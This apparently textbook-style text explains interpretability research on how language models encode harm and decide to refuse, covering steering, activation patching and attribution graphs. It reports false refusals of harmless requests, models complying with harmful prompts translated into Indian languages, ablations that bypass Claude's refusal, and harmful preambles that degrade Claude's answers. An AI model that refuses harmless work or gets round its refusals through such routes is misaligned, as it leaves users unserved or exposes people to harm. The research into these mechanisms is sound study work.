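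For each prompt, Dasdan and colleagues collected a list of unusually active neurons from Transluce, a platform that attaches an AI-written description to every neuron. The list ranks neurons by how active they are relative to their own extreme values. The researchers labelled a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a word such as "moral", "harm" or "justice", except for 88 neurons they had excluded as false matches.

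Dasdan and colleagues distinguish four things that such an audit could measure. The first is prevalence, the share of listed neurons with an ethics label, which was about 5 per cent in every group of prompts. The second is ranking. The first ethics-labelled neuron had a median rank of 3 in the trolley variants and 9 in the other prompts. The third is behaviour, meaning the verdicts themselves. Of the 31 trolley answers, 19 recommended intervening, 11 gave no definite recommendation, and 1 recommended against intervening, in a case about killing a homeless person to save five wealthy people. The fourth is causal contribution, or whether the ethics-labelled neurons influence the verdict. Dasdan and colleagues did not measure this, and they state clearly that the other three measures can't substitute for it.

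Ethics could play more than a small part in the model's answers, even with a prevalence of 5 per cent. Weighing five deaths against one takes some representation of numbers, people and trains, and neurons with those descriptions could carry much of the moral reasoning. We also don't know whether 5 per cent is high or low, because there were no non-moral prompts for comparison.

The ranking is more suggestive, but it depends heavily on a single neuron in layer 16, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism and saving people. Without that neuron's ethics label, the median rank in the trolley variants goes from 3 to 6 in one group and 7 in the other. Moral vocabulary in the prompt also doesn't guarantee a high rank. When the prompt asked the model to rank the moral foundations, the first ethics-labelled neuron came 78th.

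Even a robust ranking would not show whether the neurons became active before or after the model reached its verdict. Transluce computes the scores over the whole conversation, including the model's answer. If the model writes "this is a classic ethical dilemma", a neuron for ethical dilemmas may be active because of that sentence, without having influenced the verdict. Dasdan and colleagues also had to collect the neurons and the verdicts in separate runs, and the model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The listed neurons may therefore come from an answer with a different verdict from the one they counted.

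### When harm and refusal come apart

A model's encoding of harm doesn't settle whether it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the two often disagree. In three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they compared activations at the end of the user's request with activations at the end of the whole input, where the model is about to answer. At the end of the request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the input, they grouped mainly by whether the model went on to refuse.

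Zhao and colleagues studied false refusals using harmless XSTest prompts that the models had refused. They checked whether the activations at the end of each prompt were closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. The activations were closer to those of harmless requests for all of these prompts in Llama 2, 92 per cent in Qwen2 and 79 per cent in Llama 3. If the Python refusal is like most of these, the first premise of the tempting argument is false, because the model doesn't encode the request as harmful. Something else would then have produced the refusal, perhaps a superficial feature of the wording, but we can't identify it from the grouping.

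Zhao and colleagues also steered the models along a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, which were almost at right angles in Llama 2 (a cosine of about 0.1). Steering along either one could make a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals couldn't tell them apart. The researchers therefore added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. A model that rates a request as more harmful should then give the more agreeable answer. Steering along the harmfulness direction did change "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left the "No" in place. The test is clever because a direction that merely made negative words more likely would have failed it.

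Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, applied the distinction to a practical problem. Models that refuse a harmful request in English will often comply with it in a language that has less training data. An obvious guess is that they fail to recognise the harm. Kompella and Mahajan examined Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and Indian languages, using 100 harmful prompts with harmless twins, translated into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. They computed a harm direction for each language. At layer 11, the English direction had an average cosine of 0.90 with the Indian ones, which had an average cosine of 0.95 with each other. The model thus encodes harm in almost the same direction in all six languages, and yet its refusals are uneven. (The paper gives compliance rates for a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which went along with 28 per cent of harmful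 prompts in the Indian languages and 7 per cent in English.)

Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap "is not a detection failure" and arises later in the model. They have some evidence that it arises later. Most of Sarvam-30B's layers contain 128 alternative MLPs, known as experts, and send each token through only six of them. The experts most closely related to harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages at layer 11 (0.43, where 1 means identical sets) and hardly at all in the last layer (0.03).

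The first half is less secure, because a cosine ignores length. At layer 11, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts pointed the same way in Hindi as in English, but its length was 37.4 in English and only 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. Probes for harm were also about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. Weaker detection in the Indian languages could account for part of the gap.

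Their steering experiment is compatible with this. They added the harm direction at layer 10 while Sarvam-30B was answering harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously complied with. The model then refused 65 per cent of them, but only 4 per cent of harmless requests. Adding a random direction of the same length produced refusals in about 13 per cent of the harmful cases. Strengthening Sarvam-30B's harm encoding therefore changes its verdict, even though the harm direction is almost at right angles to the change in activations that accompanies a refusal. In the base version of Gemma, by contrast, the encoding of framing seems to have no such effect.

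### A test of use

These cases suggest a working test: a model uses an encoding to reach a verdict if changing only that encoding changes the verdict. Rewriting the prompt changes too much. Replacing "a Python process" with "a person" changes the harm reading, but it also changes the topic and every other activation from that word onwards. The test therefore requires changing the encoding inside the model while keeping the prompt the same.

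There are two ways to test whether a model judges by an association it holds, and they test different things. The method in *Amnesic Probing* removes the information and measures how the output changes. In the historian's case, we would make her forget the origin of "Quaker" and mark the essay again. Barez and colleagues contrast this with copying the information in from another run, which tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Steering is closer to the second method. The result on Sarvam-30B shows that the model can refuse because of its harm encoding, but not that the encoding caused any particular refusal. To explain the Python refusal, we would have to remove the harm encoding on that prompt and see whether the model still refuses.

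It is hard to change the encoding without changing anything else. Any large enough disturbance can alter a verdict, so a researcher needs to compare the result with those of random changes of the same size, as Konrad et al. and Kompella and Mahajan did. It also helps to ask a second question on which the encoding should push the answer the opposite way, as Zhao et al. did.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. In *Shingeki no Features*, steering along the average framing direction recovered less than 5 per cent of the gap between the sympathetic and condemning verdicts, although removing four directions from a similar model took away most of it. In Sarvam-30B, adding the harm direction in a single pass had no lasting effect, because the increase in the refusal token's score had disappeared by the last layer. Adding it again for each new token did produce refusals.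 In both cases, a researcher who stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that the encoding played no part. So if the chatbot still refuses the Python request after we remove the harm direction, the encoding may have played no part, or the model may hold the same information in directions that we left in place.

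## Locating a judgement by swapping activations between two runs

Suppose a chatbot refuses to answer "How do I kill a Python process?" but answers "How do I stop a Python process?" The prompts differ in one word, so somewhere between that word and the first token of the answer, the difference turns into a refusal. *Activation patching* can help find where, by copying an activation from one run of a model into another and measuring how much the answer changes. The layer 20 swap that shifted Gemma's verdicts on the fictional dilemmas was an example of activation patching.

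### A single swap

The version in *PatchLens* (2026) takes two prompts and three runs. The *clean* prompt produces the behaviour we want to explain, which here is the refusal of the "kill" question. The *changed* prompt (most papers call it "corrupted") is as similar as possible but doesn't produce that behaviour. We then do the following:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
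2. Run it on the changed prompt and record the answer.
3. Run it on the changed prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the saved one, and let the model compute everything after that as usual.

To measure the answers, we can use the logit difference from earlier, the logit of "I" (which opens a refusal) minus the logit of "To" (which opens a helpful answer). Say it is +3 in the clean run, −1 in the changed run and +2 in the patched run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change that the swap causes by the whole gap between the two prompts:

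share restored = (patched − changed) / (clean − changed) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 0.75

A share of 0 means that the swap did nothing, and 1 means that it brought back the whole effect.

One such number isn't very informative, so researchers repeat the swap at every layer and position. We know some of the results in advance. Patching the position of "kill" before the first layer turns the changed prompt into the clean one, so the share is 1. It is also 1 if we patch the last position after the last layer, because the model computes its scores from there. We want to know how the effect gets from "kill" to the last position. If the share at "kill" fell from 1 to 0 between layers 10 and 14, and the share at the last position rose over the same layers, we would look for attention heads in those layers that carry the information forward.

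The shares from different places don't have to add up to 1. The same information passes through one layer after another, so ten layers in a row could each restore 0.75.

We can also copy in the other direction, from the changed "stop" run into the clean "kill" run, and see whether the refusal disappears. This tests whether an activation is necessary for the refusal, whereas copying from the clean run into the changed run tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit of two parts, A and B. If a refusal requires both parts, copying the clean A into the changed run does nothing, because B is still missing, but copying the changed A into the clean run breaks the refusal. If either part is enough by itself, the clean A restores the refusal, and the changed A doesn't break it because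 B is still there.

### Direct and indirect effects

The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method. A drug may act on a disease directly. It may also act indirectly, by giving patients headaches for which they take aspirin, which itself affects the disease. The direct effect is what the drug would do if patients' aspirin use stayed the same. The indirect effect is what the change in aspirin use would do without the drug.

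In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) made what they call a first attempt to apply this analysis to language-processing models, with a model's components taking the place of the aspirin. They studied gender bias. In one example, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1 per cent of the time and "she" 22.4 per cent, a "he"-to-"she" ratio of 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the figures are 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, and the ratio is 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

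They measured a neuron's indirect effect by keeping the word "nurse" but setting the neuron to the value it has when the word is "man". This is activation patching under another name. They measured the direct effect by changing the word to "man" while holding the neuron at its "nurse" value. For attention heads, they changed "she" to "he" in longer sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which a model can continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, changing 10 heads had as much effect as changing all 144. The direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect, which isn't guaranteed in a model with nonlinear steps.

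Changing neurons one at a time in the same model, by contrast, gave effects that summed to 4.0, while changing them all at once gave an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons work together and amplify each other's effects. But this conclusion depends on measuring bias as a ratio of probabilities. If ten components each added 0.5 to the logit difference without interacting, each would multiply the ratio by 1.65, an effect of 0.65, so the separate effects would sum to 6.5. Together they would multiply the ratio by 148, an effect of 147. Some of the apparent amplification could come from the metric in the same way. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences partly because the residual stream is a sum, so contributions to a logit difference mostly add up too.

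An indirect effect shows that a component matters, but not how it affects the answer. Suppose a head in layer 5 carries "kill" to the last position, and patching either this head or a neuron in layer 20 changes the refusal. The head may affect the answer only through the neuron, or it may affect the answer directly while the neuron reads the same signal and strengthens it. Ordinary patching gives the same results in both cases.

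*Path patching* can separate them. We give the neuron the input it would have received if only the head's contribution had changed, and leave the inputs of all other components unchanged. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes this as an extension of patching from components to the connections between them. It can find things that simple swaps miss. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 on a well-studied task, completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier work had identified three heads that copy the right name into the answer. Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the three when they swapped one head at a time and measured the logit difference.

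### The Knobe effect

In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme and says he doesn't care what it does to the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent said he had harmed it intentionally. When it helped the environment, only 23 per cent said he had helped it intentionally, although his attitude was the same in both stories. It is controversial whether this difference is a mistake, since Knobe himself thinks moral judgement is part of the ordinary concept of intention.

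Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the same asymmetry in three open models. They used 80 short scenarios, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill caused the deaths intentionally. They collected 283 ratings per scenario, from both the base and the post-trained version of each model, and subtracted the average rating for helpful side effects from the average for harmful ones.

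Post-training made the gap much larger in all three models. In an earlier study, 22 people rated some of the same scenarios, giving averages of 7.62 and 4.47. Only Gemma's gap was larger than their gap of 3.15.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the base model | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Gap in the post-trained model | 1.60 | 1.67 | 3.83 |
| Smallest gap after a swap at one layer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
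| Layer they patched for the benchmark tests | 11 | 15 | 19 |

To find out where the gap arises, Raimondi and colleagues swapped activations between two models instead of the usual two prompts. They ran the same scenario through the base model and the post-trained model, took the base model's residual stream after a given layer, and put it into the post-trained model, which computed the rest. In each model they found a layer at which this removed all or nearly all of the gap. They conclude that the bias is in a small set of middle-to-late layers and that patching a single critical layer is enough to remove it.

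This locates the judgement less precisely than it seems to. The residual stream after layer 11 contains everything that layers 1 to 11 have added to it, so the swap replaces the output of all eleven layers. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this with a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a later neuron combines the two words. Swapping in the neuron's output from the clean run restores the answer by itself, but only because that output already depends on what the head copied.

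The patched Llama is a hybrid, with about a third of its layers from the base model and the rest from the post-trained one. The result shows that the post-trained layers can't produce the gap when they start from the base model's activations, so some of what post-training changed in the first third of the model must be necessary for the gap. It doesn't show that layer 11 or the later layers hold the bias. The result is informative because the gap shrinks early. It was bound to shrink towards the base model's level at some point, because a swap after the last layer would leave almost nothing of the post-trained model.

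The zeros are suspicious because they are lower than the gaps in the base models that supplied the activations. They may be this low because they are the smallest values among dozens of layers. The hybrid may instead give much the same rating whatever the scenario, which would also produce a gap of zero. To rule this out we would need the two average ratings, but the table of patching results gives only the difference between them.

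The separate benchmark scores don't support Raimondi and colleagues' description of the swap as "surgical". They checked whether it damages the models and found that accuracy, averaged over four standard benchmarks, fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. But Mistral's accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, fell from 55.9 to 46.1 per cent, and gains on two other tests offset the loss. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the swap undid 80 per cent of the change that post-training had made to Llama's score, 96 per cent for Mistral and 79 per cent for Gemma. The swap seems to have removed a large part of what post-training changed in general, including the Knobe effect.

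A more precise test would replace only what one layer adds to the stream and leave the rest unchanged. The reverse swap, from the post-trained model into the base model, would also help by showing whether the gap appears there. The study gives good evidence that post-training produces or greatly amplifies the Knobe effect in these models, but much weaker evidence about where in the models this happens.

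### Good news and bad news

A second study, *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026), found what looks like a difference in depth between positive and negative judgements. It used three small post-trained models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and prompts that announce good or bad news, such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today". The bad-news version replaces "accepted into" with "rejected from". The changed prompt for both was a neutral version, in which the writer has just received an email about the programme.

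The score was the average log probability of words like "congratulations" and "wonderful" as the next word, minus the average for words like "okay", "noted" and "sorry". Venkatesh copied activations from the good-news or bad-news run into the neutral run, layer by layer, and recorded where the effect on the score peaked. The peak was typically 53 to 66 per cent of the way through the model for good news and 14 to 27 per cent for bad news.

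The shared neutral prompt controls for topic, because a model that reacts only to the mention of a PhD programme should respond to good and bad news in the same way. Good news raised the score and bad news lowered it in 69, 80 and 85 per cent of cases in the three models. The control is more convincing than the paper claims, because Venkatesh compares these figures with a chance level of 50 per cent, while a model that reacted only to the topic would almost never show opposite signs.

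It can't exclude a reaction to single words, though. "Rejected" and "failed" may be easy to recognise without much context, and Venkatesh offers this as a simpler explanation for the early peak. Evidence from other models makes it plausible. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) built directions for 171 emotions in six versions of Gemma 2. Even the directions built from the embedding table alone, before any layer had run, correlated at about 0.5 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. One of Venkatesh's prompts, in which biopsy results "came back positive", suggests a way to test the explanation, because it gives bad news using a pleasant word. If a model merely recognises unpleasant words, prompts like this shouldn't produce an early peak.

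There are other reasons for caution about the early peak:

- The control for topic isn't always in place. One of the printed examples pairs bad news about regaining lost weight with a neutral sentence about a long hike.
- Of the words on the negative side of the score, only "sorry" is clearly negative. The score therefore measures warmth against flatness more than good against bad.
- The paper defines the peak as the layer with the "maximum" effect on the score. Bad news should lower the score, so if Venkatesh kept the sign, the peak for bad news would be the layer where the swap lowered it least. The definitions leave this unclear.

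The steering results fit the same pattern. In every model, adding the good-news direction raised the score on at least 92 per cent of neutral prompts. The effects of the bad-news direction varied between models and were weak in two of the three. Venkatesh concludes that models process good and bad news separately, rather than as two ends of one axis. Hollowell's results are some evidence against this. In all six models, the main axis of variation among the emotions correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at between 0.71 and 0.78. But that axis comes from about two thirds of the way through each model, so two separate early processes could still feed into it.

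### Turning a sentiment round

In *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026) traced the behaviour to individual attention heads without swapping activations between runs. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is", where the right continuation is "bad" or a similar word, and measured the logit of the right word minus the logit of the original one. They calculated how much each head contributed directly to this difference, traced these contributions back to their sources, and then tested two heads by scaling their outputs.

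The model has two competing mechanisms. Head 5 in layer 7 attends to the label "Negative" and carries it to the last position, where the MLPs in layers 8 and 9 use it to help turn "good" into "bad". Head 1 in layer 10 attends to "good" and pushes the model to repeat it. A different head in layer 9 also attends to "good" but helps to produce "bad", so we can't tell what a head does from what it attends to.

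The study's best control changes the wording in half of the set-ups, so that the second sentence ends in "is not" and the right answer becomes "good". This mostly reversed the roles of the heads. For example, head 1 in layer 10 had worked against the right answer but now supported it. The head seems simply to copy a word from the prompt, because a head that tracked sentiment should have responded to the "not". The pattern also held across three kinds of prompt: one with only the labels and adjectives, one with a short sentence, and one with an explicit instruction. Pythia and a small Llama model had similar mechanisms but relied more on attention for the reversal than GPT-2 did.

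Nguyen and colleagues then had GPT-2 rewrite whole sentences from film reviews. Amplifying the head that carries the label raised the share of successful reversals from under 50 to over 90 per cent, while increasing the number of edits by less than 10 per cent. This is good evidence that the head can produce the reversal. But the multipliers went up to 1,024, and no ordinary prompt would produce such a strong signal from the head, so the model may respond differently to a signal of normal strength.

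### How a swap can locate the wrong thing

Copied activations are usually safer in this respect because the model produced them itself. Some studies create the changed run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the important words, but Zhang and Nanda found that this can mislead. When they traced how GPT-2 XL recalls facts about a subject, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. When they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, the peak was two to five times lower. In the task with John and Mary, noise also disrupted an early head, so that it seemed to hinder an answer it normally helps produce.

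Swapping real activations doesn't remove the problem completely, since the patched run combines parts that may never occur together. This applies to the Knobe study in particular, where the later layers of one model processed activations from another.

A swap that puts the model in an abnormal state can even look like a success. In the "stop" run, the model prefers "To" by one logit. Suppose a swap carries no information about "kill" but disrupts the computation so much that the model prefers neither token. The logit difference rises from −1 to 0, and the formula gives a share of (0 + 1)/4 = 0.25. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend looking at the two logits separately. If the logit of "To" has fallen and the logit of "I" hasn't risen, the swap may have damaged the model without restoring the refusal.

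The result depends most on the pair of prompts, because patching can only find what differs between them. *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, a preliminary 2025 study, shows the risk of matching prompts loosely, although it switched neurons off instead of swapping their activations. It looked for neurons that respond differently to moral and immoral statements. One pair contrasts a duty to shelter the homeless with "Homelessness is their own problem; society has no obligation to intervene". These statements differ in length, wording and punctuation as well as in morality. Some of the neurons the study linked to sanctity overlapped with patterns of punctuation and sentence structure, and switching them off more strongly sometimes made the text less coherent.

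The "kill" example can go wrong in the same way. The obvious partner for "How do I kill a Python process?" is "How do I kill a person?" But our chatbot refuses both, so there is hardly any difference to restore, and the share would be one small number divided by another. A researcher might switch to a chatbot that refuses only the second question. The logit difference would then be large enough to use but, as we saw earlier with this pair, the activations at "kill" are identical in the two runs. Swapping them has no effect at any layer, and the researcher could conclude that the word "kill" plays no part in refusals. Only swaps at later positions would have an effect, and they would locate the difference between software and people. That may explain why a chatbot refuses to help a murderer, but it doesn't explain why ours refuses to help a programmer.

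The pair with "kill" and "stop" is better because it keeps the topic and changes the suspect word. But "kill" is also the name of a standard command for ending a process, so the two prompts differ in how technical they sound as well as in how violent. Replacing "stop" with "end" or "quit" wouldn't remove that difference, since neither is the standard command. A useful second pair would be "How do I run the kill command?" and "How do I run the stop command?", since both sound technical. If swapping activations at the same layers and positions restores the refusal there too, the violent sense of the word is a more likely cause than the jargon.

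## Drawing the path from prompt to answer

Swapping activations can show that something in layer 12 affects a refusal, but not what it represents or what it acts on next. To find out, researchers use *attribution graphs*, which are diagrams of the features active on one prompt, with arrows for their estimated influence on each other and on the answer. An attribution graph needs no second prompt for comparison, so a badly matched pair of prompts can't distort it.

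*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one of their tests, they replaced Texas with California. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) draws such graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters.

### Building a stand-in

The main obstacle is the MLP layers. Many of their neurons are polysemantic, and each neuron applies a nonlinear function, so there is no obvious way to determine how much each input contributed to its output. A sparse autoencoder can split up the activations at one point in the model, but it doesn't show how an MLP layer computed them. A transcoder reproduces the layer's computation, so its features can replace the neurons.

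Ameisen and colleagues use *cross-layer transcoders*, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If h is the stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations at that layer and the predicted MLP output are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) h)

predicted output(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

The E's and D's are the transcoder's parameters. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a penalty for active features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, but only 235 were active per token on average. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent.

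Letting features skip layers makes the graphs shorter. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain in which one Copenhagen feature activated the next. Cross-layer transcoders replaced the chain with features in layer 1. But the real model may need those steps. In the longer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforced each other. The shorter graph doesn't show this interaction.

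The stand-in is not accurate enough to use by itself. Ameisen and colleagues tested a stand-in for a smaller, 18-layer model on prompts where the original predicted the right token with less than 80 per cent confidence. The stand-in's top prediction matched the original's only half the time.

They therefore correct the stand-in separately for every prompt. At each layer and position, they add an *error term*, the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. They also hold the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their values from the real model's run. The corrected stand-in then gives exactly the same scores as the real model on that prompt. It would do so even if the features were useless, because the error terms supply whatever the features miss.

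### From activations to arrows

With attention fixed, only multiplication and addition separate one feature from the next. The arrow from a source s to a target t therefore has an exact value:

edge from s to t = activation of s × effect of one unit of s on t

The second factor covers every route from s to t that doesn't pass through another feature, including routes through attention heads. The arrows into a feature add up to the number that is compared with its threshold.

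Take the chatbot that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, and suppose that its graph has only three nodes. K is a feature for the word "kill", H is a feature for harmful requests at the last position, and V is the verdict, the logit of "I" minus the logit of "To". K has an activation of 4. An attention head at the last position gives "kill" a weight of 0.25, and each unit of K that it brings over in full would add 2 to H's input. So

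K → H = 4 × (0.25 × 2) = 2

H has a threshold of 1.5, so it becomes active with a value of 2. Each unit of H raises V by 1.5. Each unit of K also lowers V directly by 0.25, perhaps because "kill" is the name of a command:

H → V = 2 × 1.5 = 3

K → V = 4 × (−0.25) = −1

The verdict is 3 − 1 = 2, a refusal. "Kill" pushes towards refusal through the harm feature and slightly against it through the direct route. A single patching result for the word would have merged these two effects into one number.

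The arrows are exact for this prompt, but we can't scale them up or down. If we halve K, H's input falls to 1, which is below its threshold, so H switches off. V becomes 2 × (−0.25) = −0.5, and the chatbot helps. Scaling the arrows would have given a fall in V from 2 to only 1.

If the real model's logit difference were 3 instead of 2, the missing 1 would come from an error term. Error terms have arrows going out but none coming in, so a path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace Claude's refusal of a harmful request with garbled spelling, but almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so they couldn't find out what had activated the refusal features.

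Real graphs can have millions of arrows even for short prompts, and most of them have to go. To rank the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every arrow and scale the arrows into each node so that they add up to one. If A is the table of these scaled arrows, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

A + A² + A³ + …

In the example with the error term, the arrows into V are 3, −1 and 1. Dropping the signs and dividing by the total gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. H has an influence of 0.6 on the verdict, the error term has 0.2, and K has 0.8, of which 0.2 is direct and 0.6 goes through H. K's push against refusal adds to its influence score because the ranking measures how much a node matters but not in which direction. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the total influence, which typically leaves a tenth of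 the nodes and one arrow in 500.

A person then labels the remaining features and groups those that do the same job. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three of its features respond to "Digital" in different contexts. The person can group these three into one node because only the initial D matters here. But labels are easy to get wrong. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several features for addition, even though they could check each one against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. One feature seemed to respond whenever the sum ended in 5, but it actually responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. The researchers expect the problem to be much worse for "dozens of gradations of refusal features".

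Because the graph describes the stand-in, the last step is to intervene on the real model. Ameisen and colleagues usually reverse the sign of a whole group's activations and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. A direct arrow is almost certain to pass, because the experiment uses the same weights and fixed attention that were used to calculate the arrow. In the example, suppressing K would lower H more or less automatically, so the informative test would be whether V also falls. The check is also coarse, because Ameisen and colleagues usually report the layers where the intervention works best. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they treat the graphs as hypotheses about the real model.

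### How Claude refuses

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude will advertise either product alone, but it refuses to advertise the combination because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. The refusal therefore can't come from a bad association with either word alone. Claude has to recognise that the combination is dangerous, so this request is a harder test for tracing than one with an obviously violent word.

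Claude's refusals usually begin with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from the word "I". They also checked the path in Claude itself by ablating key nodes to bypass the refusal.

They then looked for connections that hold across prompts. Starting from a feature for harmful requests in general, they worked backwards and found features for particular harms, such as backdoors in software. These are active mostly in ordinary text, whereas the general feature is active mostly in conversations where a user asks for something harmful. Working forwards, they found features for refusal. The overall path is

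particular harm → harmful request → refusal

Graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts showed a similar pattern. Several dozen features consistently influenced Claude's refusals, and they were strongly connected to each other. They also fell loosely into several groups, which suggests that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no test for harm.

The connections across prompts are less direct evidence than they appear to be. Any two features have some raw weight between them because they share the residual stream, even if they are never active together. To filter out these meaningless links, the researchers use

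adjusted weight = raw weight × average(a_s a_t) / average(a_t)

where a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and the target over many texts. A feature for backdoors and a feature for harmful requests will get a high score partly because the same texts activate both, which could happen without much influence between them. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment relies heavily on these statistics and makes some tiny raw weights look important. The 200 graphs are better evidence, since they follow influence on actual prompts.

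Lindsey and colleagues also suggest that a model learns about many separate harms during pretraining, and that post-training then connects them to a general feature that triggers refusal. They point out that transcoders trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. But a transcoder learns features from its training text, so one trained on text with few refusals would have few refusal features regardless of when the model acquired them. The suggestion is plausible, since base models already have directions for several kinds of wrongdoing, but comparing the model before and after post-training would test it better.

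On this path, a false refusal of the Python question could arise because "kill" activates a feature for violence, which then activates the harmful-request feature. Alternatively, "kill" could activate the refusal features without going through a general judgement of harm, which would fit Zhao and colleagues' results on false refusals. An attribution graph could show which explanation is right. If it's the second, correcting the model's judgement of harm wouldn't stop the false refusal.

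Some refusals have nothing to do with harm. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologises and says it can't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default. When a question is about someone familiar to Claude, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress them. Activating those suppressing features on the question about Batkin made Claude name an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. But activating the features for unknown names didn't make Claude refuse the question about Jordan.

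This case also shows that the method can miss suppressed features. The graphs include only active features, so by default the graph for the Jordan question leaves out any "can't answer" feature that his name has switched off. The researchers found out what had happened by comparing the two prompts. Similarly, if a chatbot does answer the Python question, its graph might omit the harm feature that "Python" had suppressed. The adjusted weights don't solve this, because they also handle suppression poorly.

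### What fixed attention hides

Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answered B. According to the graph, a feature active just after "(B)" promoted the answer "B". This is true, but it doesn't explain how Claude knew that 1945 was right. Attention heads had singled out the correct option, and the graph takes that selection as given. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar gap when Claude gave the opposite of "small" in French. A crucial interaction between the features for antonyms and for "large" seems to depend on where the heads attend.

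The three-node example shows why this matters for refusals. Suppose a better chatbot answers the Python question because the word "Python" changes what the head looks for, so that "kill" gets a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.25. The arrow from K to H is now 4 × (0.05 × 2) = 0.4, well below H's threshold, and the chatbot helps. "Python" has prevented the refusal, but the graph has no arrow from "Python" to show this, because it takes the attention weight of 0.05 as given.

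We can break an attention score down in a similar way, because the query at the current position and the key at an earlier one both come from streams that are sums of features. Leaving aside rescaling and error terms, the score is

score = sum over all pairs of q_i × k_j × m_ij

where q_i is the activation of feature i at the current position, k_j is the activation of feature j at the earlier one, and m_ij measures how well the head matches them. With 200 active features at each position there are 40,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions, so the full calculation soon becomes unwieldy.

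Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) used such pairs to explain why harmful text can make a model get factual questions wrong. The post presents the work as preliminary. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 multiple-choice questions, each with two options, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when the researchers put a statement of harmful intent before each question.

Guessing would give about the same figure, but so would harmful text that reversed about half of the answers and left the others alone. The figure alone therefore doesn't show whether Claude was withholding the right answer or had lost track of it. The researchers considered three explanations.

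Claude seems to have still known the right answer, because its features for "correct answer" were more active over the right option than the wrong one in about 93 per cent of cases. However, the heads that normally select the answer often attended to the wrong option. This suggests that Claude didn't select the right option and then reverse its choice at a late stage, since those heads should then have attended mainly to the right one.

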